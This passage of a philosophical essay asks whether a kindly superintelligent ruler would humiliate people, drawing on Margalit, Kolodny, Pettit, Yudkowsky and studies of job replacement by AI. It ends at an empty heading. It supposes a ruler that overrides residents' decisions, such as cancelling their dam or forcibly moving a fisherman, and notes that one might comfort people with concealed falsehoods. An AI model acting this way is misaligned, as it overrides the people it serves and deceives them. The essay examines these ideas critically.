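A benevolent superintelligence would score well on most of these measures, because it is not hostile and hostility has the strongest effect. Its status is far above any professor's, but status works by getting people to accept a lower view of themselves, and those who accept that view without finding it unfair feel ashamed rather than humiliated. If these findings carry over, kind rule might well leave people slightly ashamed of themselves and holding nothing against the ruler. But the perpetrators and audiences in these experiments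 were human. Mann and colleagues also acknowledge that people imagining a scene report the emotions they expect to have, and that it is hard to know whether they really feel them.

### What feelings can show

Even if the prediction is correct and the ruler's subjects feel no humiliation, that would be little evidence about whether they have a sound reason to feel it. In these studies, felt humiliation differs from shame because it includes a judgement that the treatment was unfair. Whether the ruler treats people unfairly is part of what we want to know, so a feeling that already includes that judgement can't be independent evidence for it.

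Hostility may make people feel more humiliated because it worsens the injury to their self-respect, or because it makes the injury easier to notice. If the second explanation is right, a kind ruler could inflict the same injury and people would be less likely to notice it. The experiments were not meant to decide between these explanations, and it is hard to see how any measurement of feelings could do so.

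Feelings of humiliation can also be badly mistaken. Lindner describes families who believe that if a daughter is raped, they must kill her to repair their humiliated honour. Their feeling may be sincere, intense and shared by their neighbours, but the daughter has given them no reason for it.

But feelings can still be evidence of humiliation. When many people understand their situation, have not been manipulated, and still feel humiliated by the same thing, they are probably responding to something real. A theory on which they are all mistaken would have to explain why. Feelings also help to show what the concept means. Vorster, Dumont and Waldzus (2025), in *Humiliation in Context*, analysed 2,635 narratives from 1,048 people and found that they see humiliation partly as an interaction, not only as an emotion. This gives some support to Margalit's view that humiliation requires someone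 who humiliates. But the people in the study had presumably been humiliated only by other humans, so the finding does not show whether that someone has to be human.

Andrejević, Hohwy and Barclay, in *Dignity Is Distinct From Respect*, tested whether the ordinary idea of dignity includes a special regard for humiliation by asking lay participants to rate how well offensive remarks and gestures fitted the description of a dignity violation. According to their subtitle, treating others with dignity "entails accounting for their self-conscious emotions". If that is right, a ruler should care whether its subjects feel humiliated even when they have no sound reason to, and it could owe them tact without having humiliated them.

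The absence of felt humiliation is weaker evidence than its presence, especially when people have lived under a ruler for a long time. Mann and colleagues suggest that people from cultures that accept large differences in power may feel less humiliated by the same incident. If the ruler's override of the dam outraged the first generation in the valley but left the third indifferent, the override would still be the same act. Yet it is hard to justify telling the third generation that it *ought* to feel humiliated. Lindner illustrates this difficulty with Karl Marx, who thought that workers who did not feel humiliated suffered from "false consciousness". Outsiders who make such claims are often wrong, and they should at least give a reason that the contented people could come to accept.

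### Nature, tool, god or agent

Whether such a reason exists depends partly on what the ruler is, because Margalit ties humiliation to human acts and omissions. An artificial ruler could fit into his account in at least four ways.

If a superintelligent ruler's decisions put its subjects in a humiliating condition, its builders and the people who could have stopped them are responsible, because building the ruler, installing it and leaving it running are human acts and omissions. Some people would instead regard the ruler as a **force of nature**, like a drought. If they were right, the residents would be in Richard's position, with plenty to lament but nobody who had humiliated them.

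Margalit argues that if no stable society can do without permanent governing institutions, their mere existence cannot be humiliating, any more than having to attend to one's bodily functions is. He is answering anarchists, who claim that all such institutions humiliate. His argument doesn't extend to rule by a superintelligence, because human beings have always lived without one. They might later become unable to manage without it, but that dependence would be a product of human history rather than a natural condition. People often mistake social arrangements for natural ones, as Aristotle did when he argued that some human beings are slaves by nature, and their mistake doesn't make the arrangements less humiliating.

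Others would call the ruler a **tool**. People who put up a fence to keep out an unwanted group may humiliate that group, though the fence itself can't. On this view the ruler's decisions can humiliate, and its makers and operators are responsible for them, just as officials are responsible when a welfare department's software wrongly cuts off payments. The makers and operators could not defend themselves by saying they never intended to cancel the dam, because humiliation does not require intent.

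But calling the ruler a tool implies that someone uses it. If the makers can still direct it, they hold final authority, and the valley is governed by a small group of people with a powerful tool. Margalit's account already covers that kind of government. If the makers can't direct it, they are responsible for having handed over power, but it seems odd to say that they are cancelling this particular dam when none of them could follow the forecast behind the decision and they may have died long before it was made. The case is odder still if the public installed the ruler by referendum. The residents' grandchildren would then have to say that their grandparents had humiliated them, which is possible but probably not the complaint they would want to make.

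Perhaps the ruler is more like a god. Margalit notes that some people see old age, disability or ugliness as humiliating in itself, a use of the word he calls secondary or metaphorical. He says these people agree with him that humiliation requires a humiliator, but they don't regard nature as neutral, because they think God directs it and can use it to lower people or raise them up. The biblical Job, for example, loses his children to a storm and his health to disease, and complains that God has stripped him of his honour.

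A superintelligent ruler fits this pattern better than nature does, because something really would have decided to cancel the dam. If a god can humiliate people, so could this ruler, and it would itself be responsible for doing so, though no court could hold it to account. Someone might object that people should be humble before such a being. In the Christian view that Margalit describes, pride is the chief sin, and nobody can humiliate a truly humble person. But believers are humble before God because they think he made them and has the right to judge them. The ruler did not make human beings, and making correct decisions about dams does not entitle it to judge people's worth.

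The last possibility is that the ruler is an **agent in its own right**, one that considers alternatives, acts for reasons and could have treated people differently. This seems to describe the ruler in the thought experiment best, since it forecasts, decides and cares about welfare, whether or not it feels anything. If non-human agents can humiliate, the ruler is responsible for its own conduct and its makers are responsible for putting it in charge, much as a government is responsible for sending out a colonial governor it can't recall. If Margalit is right that only humans can humiliate, only the makers are responsible.

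### Does it have to be a human being?

Margalit's restriction can make a practical difference even though every superintelligence has human makers, because the connection to those makers can become very remote. Suppose the present ruler is the tenth in a series, each of which designed the next. Its decisions still result from human action, but so does Richard's deformity, since his parents conceived him. Nobody would say that this makes the deformity humiliating, so a remote human cause is not enough to make something humiliating.

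A close human cause is not enough for humiliation either. If a drunken midwife had damaged Richard's spine at birth, he would have a serious grievance against her, but it is not clear that she would have humiliated him. Humiliation also seems to require conduct that treats someone as less than a person, and it is not obvious that only human beings can treat someone that way.

Margalit's remarks about God also suggest that a non-human being could humiliate. He says that people who find nature humiliating assume there is somebody behind it. He disagrees with them because he thinks nature is neutral, but he does not dispute that a non-human being could humiliate. If he excludes nature because there is nobody behind it, his reason does not exclude a superintelligence.

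Restricting humiliation to human agents gives strange results when the wrong is an omission. Suppose surgeons can straighten Richard's spine, but the health ministry refuses the operation because it thinks people who look like him are not worth the trouble. His deformity then persists because of a human decision, and he has a sound reason to feel humiliated. If a vicious superintelligence ran the hospitals and refused him in the same words for the same reason, it would be arbitrary to call him merely unlucky. Neither the ministry nor the superintelligence would humiliate him by refusing because the operation would probably kill him. The more a ruler can cure or prevent, the fewer misfortunes we can attribute to nature alone.

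There is still a good reason not to blame everything that harms people. A wolf that attacks a shepherd treats him as meat, but it does not humiliate him, because it has no idea what a person is and so cannot deny that he is one. But if intelligent beings from another planet understood human languages and laws and kept people in pens, few of those people would accept that they had no sound reason to feel humiliated just because their keepers were not human. The relevant difference seems to be whether something can recognize people as people and respond to their claims. Humans were the only beings known to have this ability when Margalit wrote his book, so he had little reason to distinguish having it from being human.

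One part of Margalit's account does resist this conclusion. If humiliation means rejecting somebody from the human family, it may seem that only members of the family can do it. But a nightclub bouncer who does not belong to the club can turn away a member. The person remains a member, so the bouncer's power is limited, but he has still rejected somebody. A ruler that controls who may live, work and marry among other people has a similar power. The argument from the family also applies only to Margalit's third sense of humiliation. An outsider can humiliate people in the other two senses, by treating them as beasts or taking away their basic control.

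So Margalit's restriction to human beings probably reflects the agents he knew and does not follow from his reasons. If a test of recognition replaces it, a superintelligence would still not necessarily be capable of humiliating people, because it might govern extremely well without any grasp of what a person is. It could keep people healthy as a thermostat keeps a room warm, and it would then be no more able to humiliate them than the wolf is. The complaint would have to be against whoever put the system in charge of people.

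## Is it humiliating simply to be inferior?

A ruler might fully understand what people are and do nothing to them except outperform them all at medicine, law, engineering and chess. Everybody would know that it was better and would still be better next year. On Margalit's definitions this would not be humiliating, though many people would probably call it that. Learning that they have less of some ability may lower people's self-esteem, but it gives them no reason to respect themselves less, because being worse at something doesn't make anyone less human.

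### The champion and the surgeon

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. He had the same kind of reason to be upset as any beaten champion. Chess players compete for rank and accept that they may lose. Programs have since become far stronger than any human player, yet people still hold world championships and admire the winners. Apparently people can keep a ranking among themselves even when programs would outrank them all.

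Suppose a hospital replaces a surgeon with a machine that saves more patients. She can hardly object on the patients' behalf, and in a world of plenty she keeps her income, but she loses more than a rank, because she may have built her life around being a surgeon. Though heavy, this is mainly a loss of self-esteem, because it concerns what she can do and how well. The hospital could humiliate her by how it handles the change. If she finds out only when her pass stops opening the doors, the hospital has treated her like a worn-out part, but the same would be true if a human had replaced her.

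Whether the successor is human does affect how people feel about being replaced. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America (Technical University of Munich, *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people*, 2019). In the basic design, participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots (Boston University, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot*, 2019). The researchers randomly assigned participants either to judge this as observers or to imagine that they were about to lose their own jobs. Of the observers, 67% preferred human replacements, but only 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs did (Reynolds, *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, 2019).

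When the researchers measured sadness, anger and frustration instead of preferences, they found the same reversal. They think this is because people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so a robot threatens their self-worth less. Even a human replacement who relied on artificial intelligence threatened participants less. But the same participants saw machines as the greater long-term threat to their place in the workforce.

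This fits the argument that inferiority is a matter of self-esteem. The surgeon may find it easier to lose her job to a machine than to a colleague, because the colleague is a human rival. But most participants were imagining their reactions, and robots in 2019 were specialized devices that were clearly not superior to people overall. People may be more likely to compare themselves with a ruler that talks, jokes and argues.

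People already compare themselves with current AI systems when the comparison flatters them. Reich and Teeny (2025) found that people became more confident in their own creative abilities after seeing jokes, stories or pictures that they thought an AI had made, because they regarded AI as a weaker performer. Kellogg Insight's *Knock knock, who's there?* describes one of the experiments, in which hundreds of people read the same joke. Those who believed that an AI had written it rated the writer's sense of humour about 16 percent lower and were about 15 percent more confident that they could write a better joke. The effect was weaker in factual domains, where people see AI as their equal or superior. Under a superintelligent ruler, people could feel better about themselves this way only if they mistakenly believed that it was worse than them at something.

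People mind losing even to a machine. *Emotionless competition at work*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that people trusted an AI much less after it outperformed them, even at a poker game unrelated to the task that followed. They doubted its goodwill and, oddly, its competence. *Creative destruction* (2026), an experiment in which people and an AI designed games for consumers, found a smaller effect on how people saw their own work. After people watched the AI design a game, their own games became more fun, creative and polished, but their pride in them fell by 0.14 standard deviations, a result at the edge of statistical significance. If the drop is real, they took less pride in better work, which is unfortunate but hardly an injury to their humanity.

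One finding should worry a defender of the ruler more. *Pro-Self or Pro-Social?*, by Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports five experiments with 850 participants on a question related to the one Granulo and his colleagues studied. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs*, being replaced by a human threatened people's sense of belonging, while being replaced by AI threatened their sense of control. Of the people replaced by AI, 41.8% then chose products with large logos, compared with 23.9% of those replaced by humans, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to signal power and status. Margalit's three senses of humiliation include loss of basic control but not a fall in self-esteem. So a machine may spare people's self-esteem but threaten their control, which he thought mattered more. However, a preference for large logos is weak evidence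 of so serious an injury, and people who lose control of a job may still control the rest of their lives.

### A position to fall from

Human beings have so far been the most capable species they know of, and a superintelligence would end that. On Margalit's account, this would not change anyone's claim to respect, and there is a good argument that he is right. If human beings deserved respect because of their superior intelligence, clever people would deserve more of it than dull ones, and newborn babies would deserve very little. Anyone who thinks that all human beings deserve equal respect must therefore already base it on something other than intelligence, and the arrival of a more intelligent being would not change that basis.

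A rival view, associated with the philosopher Gabriele Taylor, holds that humiliation involves a fall from a standing that one held or had a claim to. This explains why losing a place can be worse than never having had it. If an army demotes a general to private, he has the same rank as the recruits beside him, but only he has reason to feel humiliated by it. The champion, the surgeon and the whole species have also lost standing, so they might all seem to have a complaint.

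But it matters whether people who lose a position had a claim to it or merely held it. The duke in the passport queue had always held his place at the front but had no claim to it. If losing a position is humiliating only when people had a claim to it, someone must explain why humanity had a claim to be the cleverest species, and it is hard to see who could have owed it that. People may well have a claim to govern themselves, or to have their objections answered. A ruler that denied them these things might humiliate them, but so might a stupid dictator, so the complaint would no longer be about inferiority.

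History gives some support to the idea that humiliation depends on a claim to equal standing. Frevert (2021), in *The history of humiliation points to the future of human dignity*, argues that people could feel humiliation, and object to it, only once equal citizenship and human dignity had entered politics. While a society accepted that some people were fundamentally superior to others, those at the bottom might feel unfairly treated and even rebel, but they had a hard time feeling humiliated. From the early 19th century, servants, journeymen and factory workers in Europe took over the language of honour, which the upper classes had kept for themselves, and demanded that employers stop insulting and hitting them. Libel suits also multiplied. Many governments abolished the pillory, public flogging and branding in the 1830s and 1840s, after critics condemned these punishments as violations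 of dignity. Frevert adds that to feel humiliated, victims must see themselves as the perpetrator's equals in rights and dignity, though not in power.

This claim is probably too strong if it is about feelings, since people without any theory of equal citizenship must sometimes have felt humiliated by their equals. It would be even less plausible as a claim about reasons. A serf whipped like an ox by a steward had the same reason to consider his self-respect injured as a journeyman whipped that way by his master in 1840, even if only the journeyman had the words for it. The change around 1800 was that many more people recognized this reason and could expect others to recognize it too.

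Slavery humiliates even people born into it, which is a good reason to think that humiliation does not require a fall from a higher position. A superintelligent ruler could therefore humiliate people born under its rule, and not only the generation that saw it take over. A person born a slave has a claim to stand as other people's equal, whether or not anyone in her family ever did. In the same way, the grandchildren in the valley are owed whatever their grandparents were owed.

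It is less certain that the grandchildren would notice. They might see one another as equals and still regard the ruler as a fundamentally superior being, as many peasants once regarded lords. The peasants were wrong, because lords were ordinary people. The grandchildren would be right that the ruler was much more able than they were, but they could still be wrong to conclude that they ranked below it.

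### Kolodny on standing below another person

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a basic claim not to stand beneath other people in a social hierarchy. In a review of the book, *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2023) explains that Kolodny does not think this claim reduces to complaints about poverty, violated rights or lost freedom. The claim is also not a complaint about having less ability. Kolodny remarks elsewhere that a learned slave might be worth listening to while remaining socially inferior to his master. If a slave can stand below a less intelligent master, people might also live beside a more intelligent being without standing below it.

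Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes three forms that subordination can take on Kolodny's account. One person may have power over another, as a master has over a slave. He may have more power over third parties than she does, even if he has none over her. Or others may, for no good reason, have more regard for him than for her, treating him with more respect and courtesy and being readier to serve his interests. Pettit himself thinks that domination better explains what is wrong with such relations.

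In Pettit's reading, unequal power subordinates people only if the inequality registers with those concerned. This can happen when the stronger party uses the power or shows that he welcomes having it, or when the weaker party submits by showing fear that he will use it or gratitude that he has not. So a superintelligence that governed in complete secrecy would subordinate nobody in this sense, though it might wrong people in other ways. The resident who thanks the ruler for leaving her village alone is subordinate to it, at least if a superintelligence is the sort of thing that anyone can be subordinate to.

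In a 2025 symposium on the book, critics questioned whether hierarchy needs an identifiable superior. Elena Icardi drew on Dorothea Gädeke's account of "systemic domination", in which social norms disempower people without any particular person being their master. Gädeke's example is a taxi driver who passes a person of colour and picks up a white person further back in the queue. Kolodny (2025) replies in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* that this is a case of some people having less power than others, which his account already covered. The driver does not interfere with anyone's choice, but white passengers can get a taxi more easily. Similarly, a person in a lower caste need not have a single master, because every member of the higher caste is their superior.

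He also gives a case that he thinks Gädeke's account misses. Suppose the law sets harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on black people, but both punishments deter equally well. Nobody gains power from the difference, yet the law treats one group with more regard. A superintelligence could easily create such a hierarchy by accident. If it apologized at length for train delays in the capital but sent the valley a form letter, it would be ranking its subjects even if the trains ran equally well in both places.

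Sofia Alexandratos objected that Kolodny pays too little attention to the shared languages, customs and symbols within which people relate to one another. Kolodny answers that if some people have more influence over these frameworks than others, they have greater power over others, and the remedy is equal influence. If everyone is equally powerless to change the frameworks but the frameworks favour some people, the remedy is to change them. This answer works well for human societies. But if a superintelligence shaped everyone's language and customs, all human beings might be equally powerless and equally favoured, and on Kolodny's account there would be no inferiority among them.

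### Can anyone stand below a machine?

Kolodny holds that a person can be inferior only to another individual natural person with whom they have a genuine relationship. Pettit reports that Kolodny considers it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body, so somebody can be inferior to a tax inspector but not to the tax office. Citizens can still be inferior to the people who make up the state, which is, in words that Sharp quotes, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Kolodny thinks various safeguards can prevent this. Officials must have impersonal reasons for the power they hold and no more discretion than those reasons justify, and citizens must have an equal opportunity to influence how officials use that power.

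This helps to explain the difference between the dam inspectors and the ruler. The inspectors are people with power over the valley, but the safeguards may keep the residents from standing below them. The ruler has an impersonal reason to cancel the dam, since 300 people would die. Even though the residents have no influence over the ruler, Kolodny's account seems to acquit it before considering safeguards, because it isn't a natural person and there are no other people behind its official role.

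If this account is right, a superintelligence might preside over the most equal society that has ever existed. Every human government puts some people over others and has to make up for it with safeguards. But a superintelligence that replaced all the officials, obeyed nobody and treated everyone alike would leave no human being subordinate to another through government.

Kolodny's exclusion of "collectives or artificial persons" may not cover the ruler. He seems to have in mind bodies such as states and corporations, and his only defense of the restriction is that it "seems plausible in itself". It is plausible for a tax office partly because nobody can meet one. It would also be plausible for a superintelligence that published its decisions and never dealt with anyone. But suppose the ruler talks to each resident in its own voice. It remembers what she said about the dam last spring, teases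 her about it, tells her that it has decided otherwise, and accepts her thanks for the new pump. It is using its power over her in her presence, and she is submitting to it. That looks like a genuine relationship, and it makes sense to call the ruler her superior.

The ruler might be having the same conversation with a million other residents, which no natural person can do. Perhaps that makes it more like an office whose clerks agree about everything than a person. The difference does not seem to matter much to the resident, because whatever is talking to her can overrule her.

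The restriction could also rest on the origin of the objection to hierarchy. In a passage that Pettit quotes, Kolodny suggests that people's distaste for subordination is a legacy of the pecking order in other social animals, transformed by symbols and self-consciousness. Pecking orders form within a species, and people rarely feel ranked below an elephant. But elephants don't tell people what to do, and an objection that began within one species could extend to creatures outside it that can use the same symbols.

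Sharp's main criticism is that Kolodny grounds people's claims to a better life in their interest in flourishing, but doesn't say what interest grounds their claims against inferiority. Sharp suspects that Kolodny regards these claims as basic, and admits to not knowing what a deeper explanation would look like. Without one, it is difficult to say whether Kolodny's restriction to natural persons is justified. If inferiority is bad because it damages people's agency, a talking machine could do the same damage. The restriction would hold if inferiority is bad because human beings in particular owe one another equal standing, since a machine would not owe anyone that. But this answer needs an argument for why a being that can understand and honour such an obligation should be free of it.

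### Below the ruler, or below its owners

The account is much clearer about human beings who control the machine. Kolodny uses a principle that Sharp calls supersession. Roughly, if A controls how B uses its power over C, then C is subordinate to A. Suppose ten engineers can direct the ruler. They agree with its forecast, and it cancels the dam for the same reasons as before. The people of the valley are now subordinate to ten other human beings, although the water, the electricity and the 300 lives are the same. Most people would probably resent this more than being overruled by a machine that nobody controlled, and the job-replacement experiments suggest a similar preference. On this point Kolodny's restriction matches something that people mind.

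Even if nobody owned a superintelligent ruler, some people could rise above others. If it listened more carefully to hydrologists than to fishermen, and this affected its decisions outside hydrology, the hydrologists would have more power than the fishermen. People would soon learn to seek influence through the hydrologists' relatives. The ruler would therefore have to work to keep everyone equally far below it, and it could fail at this without favouring anybody on purpose.

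Electing the ruler might seem to remove the problem, because the people would then be at the top. Giulia Bistagnino, another contributor to the symposium, objected that Kolodny ties representatives too closely to their party platforms. Kolodny concedes that voters might choose a representative purely for her independent judgement, and that she might then be doing the people's will by following it. He considers this highly unrealistic, since voters usually care about policies. It would be much more realistic for a superintelligence, which voters might elect solely for its judgement.

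But Kolodny also says that if representatives try and fail to persuade the people by rational argument, going ahead with their decision is not democratic. The decision might still be correct. So if the ruler explained its forecast to the residents and they voted for the dam anyway, its override would be right about the dam but undemocratic. A single election long ago would not make it democratic. Sharp notes that a bondsman gains little from helping a million others choose their next master, and that Kolodny therefore requires regular elections and that the people keep control over officials after the vote.

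### Does it matter whether the superior is a person?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a kindly ruler of this sort in his December 2008 blog post *Amputation of Destiny*. His example is the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's science fiction novels, where people live in perfect health and plenty for about four hundred years while superintelligent "Minds" run their ships and cities. Yudkowsky's complaint is that the Minds take over the role of main character, whereas the usual complaint is that they meddle. He asks whether readers would prefer the same technology, lifespan, wealth and freedom without any Minds. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who defeats the White Witch while the four human children just accompany him.

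Yudkowsky believes the universe is so large that it already contains vast numbers of minds far greater than his own, and being inferior to them doesn't trouble him. He objects to such minds sharing a "playing field" with human beings, who need to be needed. It would not help to give people "cute little roles" that a Mind could perform better in a moment. No longer being needed seems a better description of the loss than "inferiority". The surgeon was presumably never the best in the world, and she did not mind, because her patients needed her.

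He treats this as one more reason not to create a *sentient* superintelligence, which might "steal their main character status" from the people already alive. *Nonsentient Optimizers*, which he had published two days earlier, discusses building AI systems that are knowably not conscious and not persons. According to a later summary, one attraction is that this would simplify many ethical issues. Together, the two posts imply that an immensely powerful but nonsentient process would not overshadow people the way a Mind would, though Yudkowsky does not really argue for this.

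The idea that a ruler would be less humiliating if it were not a person is half convincing. Such a ruler would not be a rival or the hero of anybody's story, and people do seem to compare themselves less with things they don't regard as persons. But people would be just as unnecessary under it. The children in Narnia would still be superfluous if Aslan were a very effective weapon, and a surgeon whose patients no longer need her gets little comfort from learning that her replacement has no inner life.

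Yudkowsky would rather have human beings grow into greater minds themselves, at whatever pace is good for them. He also mentions that new people could have a different emotional makeup, so that they would not feel overshadowed. That would prevent the feeling but would not remove any sound reason for it. A commenter on the post raised a difficulty with gradual growth, since among six billion people somebody will want to become a Mind at once. If one of the valley's residents did so and took over the ruler's work, he might cancel the same dams for the same reasons, just as kindly. His neighbours would then be living under someone they went to school with, and on Kolodny's account they would have a complaint against him that they may never have had against the machine.

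## Can care humiliate the people it helps?

A superintelligent ruler would feed, house and heal people as well as outperform them. Judging by old arguments about charity, this care could hurt their self-respect more than the ruler's superior abilities would.

### Charity and entitlement

Landesman (1997), a review of *The Decent Society*, summarizes Margalit's comparison of two ways of relieving poverty. In a charity society, people give out of pity. They typically feel superior and expect gratitude, which humiliates the receivers, especially if they could not help being poor. A welfare society gives the same help as an entitlement, so the people it helps keep more control over their lives and need not feel like second-class citizens. Margalit grants that welfare offices can also humiliate people, for instance when officials are rude, but he doesn't think rudeness is essential to them. A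 government can retrain its officials without changing the entitlement, whereas removing pity from charity seems harder.

An entitlement needs some basis, and in existing welfare states this is often contribution. According to a New York Review of Books review of the sociologist Richard Sennett's *Respect*, the best-supported parts of the American welfare state are retirement pensions and Medicare, the health insurance for the elderly, because taxpayers feel they have already paid for what they get. If a superintelligence did all the productive work, nobody would have paid for anything. The residents of the valley could still be entitled to water and electricity because they are human beings who need them, though they could not tell themselves they had earned them. Hospitals treat unconscious strangers on a similar basis, without asking what they have contributed.

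Citizen Network's *Love and Welfare* criticizes governments for running welfare as state charity and treating needs as deficiencies, which gives the needy a separate and devalued status. Under a superintelligent ruler, everyone would be a recipient, so that division would end. No taxpayer would resent the claimants, and nobody would feel ashamed in front of neighbours who managed without help. But the ruler would be the only giver left, and its care could still humiliate people if it gave out of pity.

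### Why pity looks down

According to *The Moral Status of Pity*, people rarely want pity, unlike compassion, and we think better of old and disabled people for not wanting to be pitied. Stramondo (2010), in *How an Ideology of Pity Is a Social Harm*, argues that pity is a power relation as well as an emotion, which explains why philosophers often praise it while the people who are pitied most do not.

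People who pity others may look down on them because they feel safe from the same misfortune. A taxpayer who could lose her own job next year isn't safe in this way, so her contribution to other people's unemployment benefits is closer to insurance than to a favour. An Australian royal commission on welfare, quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), described this attitude as one that recognizes that many citizens will need income support at some time in their lives. A superintelligence will never be unemployed or old, or need a dam, so if all help from a safe position is pity, then all the help it gives as a ruler is pity.

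Aristotle believed nearly the opposite. In the *Rhetoric* he defines pity as pain at an undeserved evil that we might expect to befall ourselves or our friends. Carr (1999) explains in *Pity and Compassion as Social Virtues* that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum bases her account of compassion on this definition. In her account, people feel compassion only if they believe that something similar could happen to them. On these accounts, an invulnerable ruler could feel neither pity nor compassion for anyone.

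Carr thinks that this requirement makes both emotions too self-centred. He says that compassion requires entering another person's "heart and mind" and understanding the suffering in terms of that person's own values. In an example he takes from Lawrence Blum, a father is distressed that his son has joined the CIA. Someone who would be proud of such a son can still feel compassion for the father. Blum also says that people can feel compassion for someone burned by napalm without believing that it could ever happen to them. If Carr and Blum are right, a helper's safety from the same suffering does not make the help condescending. A superintelligence might even be better at compassion than human officials, because it could understand the residents' values better.

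But Carr's account also creates a difficulty for the ruler. He holds that compassion means feeling *with* someone, so people can have it only for suffering that the sufferer feels. He discusses Nussbaum's example of an undernourished woman in rural India who doesn't know what it is like to be healthy and doesn't think her lot a bad one. Others can pity her, but they can't share a suffering that she doesn't feel. A superintelligence would presumably notice many misfortunes of this kind. It would know how much healthier and happier the residents could be, and which of their plans would fail, even when the residents were cheerful about them, as they were when they voted for the dam. So on Carr's account much of the ruler's concern for them would have to be pity, because it knows more than they do.

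Pity can also lead to bad help. Załuski (2023), in *Beware of Pity*, distinguishes two kinds. One is a mixture of contempt for the sufferer and pleasure in one's own power, which a benevolent ruler would not feel. The other is an impatience to stop the pain of watching somebody suffer. Załuski illustrates this second kind with Stefan Zweig's novel of the same name, in which a young officer gives a disabled woman's family false hope of a cure and becomes engaged to her out of pity. He then denies the engagement to his comrades, and she kills herself. A ruler that aimed only at reducing distress might likewise comfort people with falsehoods, and it would be much better at hiding them.

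Following the political theorist Hannah Arendt, Załuski argues that sympathy in politics is almost bound to become pity. Arendt thought that compassion can respond only to particular people, so a politician who feels for "the poor" as a class does so from a distance. This may be true of human politicians because they can know so few of the people they govern. A superintelligence could attend to every resident individually, so it might be the first ruler able to feel compassion for a whole population.

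### Paternalism as an insult

The ruler would do some of this good against people's wishes. Margalit discusses such cases in his answer to the anarchists, where he considers the reply that an institution can go against people's priorities for the sake of their real interests. He notes the familiar objection that people have a right to make mistakes about what is best for them. He adds that paternalism is especially humiliating when it claims to speak for people's true interests, because it treats them as immature.

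The philosopher Isaiah Berlin makes a similar complaint in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He agrees with Immanuel Kant that paternalism is the greatest despotism imaginable, although he doesn't think it is more oppressive than brutal tyranny. His reason is that it insults a person's conception of himself as a human being who makes his own life according to his own purposes and is entitled to others' recognition as one. Berlin says these purposes need not be rational or benevolent.

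Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that paternalism is insulting because of the judgement behind it. He defines A as treating B paternalistically when A tries to improve B's life with regard to a decision or situation B faces, because of a negative judgement about B's ability to handle it well, even with the relevant information. This does not require force. Someone who gives a beggar a sandwich instead of money because he thinks the beggar would waste the money is acting paternalistically. Quong considers this presumptively wrong because it denies that the other person, as a free and equal citizen, has the capacity to plan and pursue a good life.

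Under the clause about information, the ruler makes no negative judgement about the residents' ability if it believes they would drop the dam project once they saw its forecast. In that case, it can simply show them the forecast. It does judge their ability negatively if it believes they would misunderstand the forecast or build the dam anyway.

Even then, cancelling the dam is not purely paternalistic. The 300 people it would kill presumably include children, and neighbours who voted against it. Governments ordinarily protect people from one another, and Margalit assumes that even anarchists would accept that a football referee can send off a rowdy player without humiliating anyone. In a purer case, an old fisherman lives alone by the river, where the ruler forecasts a flood. He understands and believes the forecast but would rather die in his own house than live anywhere else, and the ruler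 gently carries him up the hill anyway.

### When the judgement is true

Colonial officials used to say that their subjects were unfit to govern themselves, and husbands said much the same about their wives. One good reply was that they were wrong. That reply would not work against a superintelligence, because it really would be much better than people at predicting floods, diseases and perhaps which marriages will be unhappy.

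There is a good case that judging people to be less competent does not insult them if the judgement is true. A customer has no reason to feel humiliated when a pharmacist refuses to sell him two drugs that would kill him in combination, even though she has judged that he knows less about drugs than she does. Stopping a small child from running into the road does not insult her, because she is immature. If treating adults as immature is insulting only because they are mature, it might not be insulting when a superintelligence does it, since they are immature compared with it. The ruler would also judge everyone this way, so it would not mark anyone as less competent than his neighbours. Flattering the residents by pretending that they knew as much about hydrology as it did would not be very respectful either.

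Sometimes a helper also has to disbelieve what people say about their own lives. Lindner's encyclopedia entry *Humiliation* describes a battered wife who tells a social worker that the beatings are her husband's way of loving her. The social worker thinks she is wrong and wants to rescue her. It would be strange to call the social worker's disbelief an insult.

On the other hand, Margalit's right to make mistakes would be worthless if people lost it whenever they were about to make one. The right is meant to hold even when the paternalist knows better. A man may admit that he is hopeless with money, and his shrewd neighbour may have known it for years, but the neighbour is still not entitled to take over his bank account. The man could object to the takeover without claiming that the neighbour had underestimated him.

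This second argument is better. The fact that someone would get a decision wrong does not imply that it is not theirs to make, and the insult lies mainly in inferring one from the other. The ruler needs a further reason to take the decision away. In the valley it has one, because other people would die, but it has no such reason to move the fisherman. He has not even made an error, since he agrees with the ruler about the flood and disagrees about what his remaining years are for. However intelligent the ruler is, moving him treats his purposes as though they did not count, which is what Berlin objected to.

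The hardest cases lie between these two. Suppose the fisherman doesn't believe the forecast, but says he would leave if he did. John Stuart Mill thought it was acceptable to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The ruler could give the same reason for overriding the fisherman, and probably for most of its interventions, because people would often doubt true forecasts they couldn't check. Each intervention would then serve the person's own aims, so it would be hard to call any one of them an insult. But someone corrected this way every day would still have his aims without doing the work of pursuing them. Children put up with such treatment partly because it will end when they grow up, but it would not end for the fisherman.

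Helpers can tell people what to do and still respect them. Sennett compares two women who worked with poor immigrants in Chicago around 1900. Jane Addams regarded her clients' autonomy as sacrosanct. Mother Cabrini, an Italian nun, told hers to straighten up and become good Americans, and they loved her for it. The New York Review of Books concludes that it would be very odd to deny that Cabrini respected them, since she thought they were her equals in the eyes of God. A superintelligence might also think people were its equals in some way that matters more than competence. But Cabrini's clients could presumably ignore her advice, and she lacked a superintelligence's power to override them.

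### Proving that one has failed

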